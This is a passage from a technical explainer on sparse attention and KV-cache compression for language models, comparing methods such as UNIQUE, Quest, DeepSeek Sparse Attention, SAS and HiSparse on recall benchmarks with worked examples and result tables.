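Here B is the number of tokens in a block and σ is the typical distance of its keys from their average. With λ = 1, the offset would equal the extra score of a key that lies a distance σ from the average in exactly the query's direction. Deng and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in all their experiments.

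The examples from the Quest and MoBA sections show what the offset does. The query is (1, 1), and the answer is in A in the first pair and C in the second.

| Block | True scores of its keys | Average key | Minimum and maximum | UNIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (answer) | 4 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0 and 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C (answer) | 4 and −6 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| D | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average picks A correctly but misses C, and Quest's rule does the opposite. UNIQUE picks C but scores the first pair as a tie. Any λ between 0.4 and 0.5 would get both pairs right, but no single value is always correct for real blocks.

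UNIQUE stores one vector and one number per block, where Quest stores two vectors. It can therefore use 8-token blocks with about the same memory traffic as Quest's summaries of 16-token blocks.

Deng and colleagues compared the methods on Ministral-3-8B with 32K-token RULER prompts. The paper's text sometimes gives budgets in blocks, but its tables define them in tokens.

| Method | Budget (tokens) | S-3 | MK-2 | MK-3 | Average of 13 tasks |
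|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | all | 99.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 93.2 |
| Quest | 2,048 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 91.7 |
| UNIQUE | 2,048 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| Quest | 512 | 91.0 | 95.8 | 53.0 | 84.1 |
| UNIQUE | 512 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.6 | 90.8 |

Reading 1/64 of the prompt, UNIQUE copied nearly every UUID, while Quest lost almost half of them on the hardest task. Most of UNIQUE's remaining loss came from a task that asks for the most common words in a long list, where it scored 62.9, compared with 88.5 for the full cache. The model has to read most of the list to count the words, so a better ranking can't help much. On LongBench-Pro, UNIQUE lost about one point at the same budget, while Quest lost 16.

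It isn't clear how much of this comes from the offset. Deng and colleagues tested removing it only on speech recognition, not on needle tests, where one strong key in a block matters more. Without the offset, the average error rate on speech recognition rose from 18.6% to 19.1%. Quest's was 21.9%, so most of the improvement over Quest remained.

### Estimating what the unread entries would add

A selector can find the best entries and still produce the wrong output if many unread entries each hold a little weight. Suppose one entry has a weight of 20 before softmax divides by the total, and 80 others have a weight of 1 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the values be single numbers, 5 for the first entry and 1 for the others. With the full cache, the head's output is

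$$z = \frac{20 \cdot 5 + 80 \cdot 1}{20 + 80} = 1.8$$

If the head reads only the first entry, its output is 5. That entry is the best possible choice, but the other entries held 80% of the weight, and softmax moves all of that weight to the first entry.

*Top-K Retrieval with Fixed-Size Linear-Attention Completion* (Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) corrects this bias by estimating the missing part of both sums. The head reads only the top-k entries and the first and latest tokens exactly. In the example, even if the head estimated each missing sum as 72 instead of 80, the output would be 172/92, or 1.87.

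The estimate has to take little computation, or it would cancel the saving. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two transformed vectors:

$$\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}) \approx \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k_i)$$

The model no longer has to compare the query with each key separately. It can sum the transformed keys and their products with the values in advance, and each new query needs only these totals. The size of the totals depends on the transformation, not on the length of the text. The method doesn't change the model's weights or cache format, so it works on models that are already trained.

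*ResKV* (2026) applies the same idea after eviction. It replaces groups of deleted tokens with summaries, each made of an average key, an average value and a count c. At each step, a summary joins the softmax with the score

$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{q \cdot \bar{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \log c_j + \log g$$

Adding log c makes a summary of 40 tokens weigh as much as 40 tokens with the average key. The gate g scales all the summaries according to how strongly the best kept entry matches the query. ResKV builds the summaries once, after prefill, and doesn't update them during a long answer.

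Such estimates work better for attention spread over many entries than for recovering one missing digit. Block C has two keys, which score 4 and −6. Ignoring the division by the square root of d, their true combined weight is e⁴ + e⁻⁶, or about 55. A summary with their average score of −1 would have a weight of 2e⁻¹, or about 0.7, so the answer would contribute almost nothing to the output. Even with the right weight, the summary would return the average of the two values instead of the digit.

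A better estimate in one layer may not improve the final output either. *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity* (2026) tests this by using the estimate in a single layer and plain exact top-k in all the others. It finds cases where that layer's output moves closer to that of full attention but the model's final output does not. Later layers compute new queries from the changed output and may choose different entries.

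### Training the selector or the model

Training can improve which tokens a selector picks. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), used in DeepSeek's V3.2 model, a trained component called the lightning indexer stores one short extra key for every token. It uses these keys to score all earlier tokens and passes the highest-scoring ones to attention. Because it picks single tokens, a digit is scored by its own key instead of a summary shared with its neighbours.

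Deng and colleagues added DSA to Ministral-3-8B and fine-tuned the model with a budget of 512 tokens. It scored 36.8 on the English part of LongBench-Pro, against 36.6 for full attention with the same fine-tuning. Their speech test is closer to exact recall because it counts a name as correct only if every word is right. On Brazilian Portuguese recordings, DSA got 20.0% of names wrong and full attention 19.0%. The error rate over all words was 27.9% for DSA and 21.0% for full attention, so DSA recognized names almost as well but made more errors on ordinary speech. Neither test includes random strings.

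Training a selector is difficult because picking the top k is a yes-or-no decision, so the model's prediction errors give the selector no signal about how to change. One earlier method, SeerAttention-R, trains the selector to imitate full attention in each layer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAS*, use the prediction errors directly. During training, they turn the selector's block scores into positive weights g that add up to 1, and add their logarithms to the attention scores:

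$$z = \mathrm{softmax}(qK^\top + \log g)\,V$$

A block's weight now affects the output smoothly, so ordinary training can adjust it. The model's parameters stay fixed, and after training the selector picks the highest-scoring blocks of 64 tokens.

On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B solved 71% of problems with full attention. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, it solved 69% with SAS and 56% with SeerAttention-R. SAS did better than SeerAttention-R even though, in almost every layer, the blocks it selected held less of the full model's attention. Like RocketKV's lead over exact top-k, this suggests that keeping the most attention is the wrong target.

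On RULER, SAS also beat SeerAttention-R on prompts of 16K tokens or more, but both fell far behind full attention as the prompts got longer. These are average scores for Qwen3-14B with a budget of 4,096 tokens, using selectors trained on sequences of 64K tokens:

| Method | 4K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 95.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 82.2 |
| SeerAttention-R | 95.3 | 76.8 | 65.0 | 42.3 | 22.4 |
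| SAS | 95.3 | 83.4 | 66.8 | 45.9 | 30.0 |

Li, Zhu and colleagues blame the block summaries, which blur small details. UNIQUE's results support this explanation, since it lost only 2.4 points at 32K with an eighth of the budget and no training. The models differ, and UNIQUE's blocks were also eight times smaller.

Another option is to train the model to work with a reduced cache. *Learning how to Forget* (Seeger, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B while an eviction rule deleted cache entries. The training run records which entries the rule deleted and repeats those deletions when it computes the weight updates. It also stores only the changes between successive cache states, which lets it run on a single 40 GB graphics card.

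They compared this with a model fine-tuned on the same tasks with full attention. Both models then answered with a cache of 32,768 tokens, which is 1/8 of a 256K prompt or 1/4 of a 128K prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Eviction rule | Fine-tuned with full attention | Fine-tuned with eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number in filler, 256K | first and latest tokens | 13 | 13 |
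| One number in filler, 256K | H2O | 7 | 43 |
| One number in filler, 256K | H2O, corrected for age | 31 | 96 |
| UUID for a given key, 128K | first and latest tokens | 13 | 48 |
| UUID for a given key, 128K | H2O | 2 | 1 |
| UUID for a given key, 128K | H2O, corrected for age | 1 | 52 |

The first model scored 91% on the number and 100% on the UUID when it also used full attention at test time. The corrected rule divides each token's total attention by the time it has spent in the cache, which removes H2O's preference for old tokens. With this rule, the fine-tuned model found the number as reliably as with full attention. Training can't give a window this ability, and its 13% is about the chance that the number falls in the eighth of the text it keeps. On UUIDs, the best result with a quarter of the prompt in memory was about half of full attention's score.

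Part of the gain on other tasks came from answer format. The model trained with full attention often rambled when it ran with a reduced cache, and the stricter scoring rules counted rambling answers as errors.

Anyone can apply Quest and SnapKV to a finished model, but all these methods require training first. SAS is the least intrusive, since it trains only the selector and an operator can still switch back to full attention. The other approaches change the model, as do RAT+ and MoBA's key convolution, so each new model needs its own training run and new tests of its general abilities. A model trained for one eviction rule may also do badly with another. Seeger and colleagues say that DSA has to be part of pretraining, which makes pretraining much more expensive. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can be enough, at least for an 8B model.

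### Moving unread entries off the GPU

Even a perfect selector doesn't save memory on the graphics card (GPU) if the full cache stays there for later queries. *HiSparse* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GLM-5.1, which uses DSA and reads 2,048 tokens per query. A 128K-token request stores 13 GB of cache, but each step reads only 1/64 of it. On a server with eight H200 cards, requests with 32K tokens of input and 8K of output filled the available memory once about 60 were running, although the processors could have handled more.

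HiSparse keeps the complete cache in the server's ordinary memory and gives each request a small, fixed space on the GPU. After the selector chooses tokens for a layer, HiSparse checks which of them are already on the GPU, fetches the others and drops the entries that have gone unused the longest. Attention reads the same entries as it would without HiSparse, so the output doesn't change.

Fetching every selected entry from main memory would take too long. GLM-5.1 would have to move about 200 MB per generated token, or 7 GB per second for each request, and a dozen requests would overload the connection between the GPU and main memory. Successive tokens tend to use the same entries, so keeping recent ones on the GPU avoids most of this traffic. When the GPU had room for twice as many tokens as a step reads, it already held 87% of the selected entries, which cuts the traffic to a little under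 1 GB per second for each request. For a 128K-token request, this takes about 0.4 GB of GPU memory, or 1/32 of the full cache.

HiSparse raised the server's peak output by up to 4.7 times on long prompts by fitting more requests on the same hardware. It also works with Quest. It weakens the main argument for deleting entries, since the whole cache no longer has to fit on the GPU. The server still needs enough ordinary memory to hold the cache, and the model still doesn't read a digit that the selector ranks too low.
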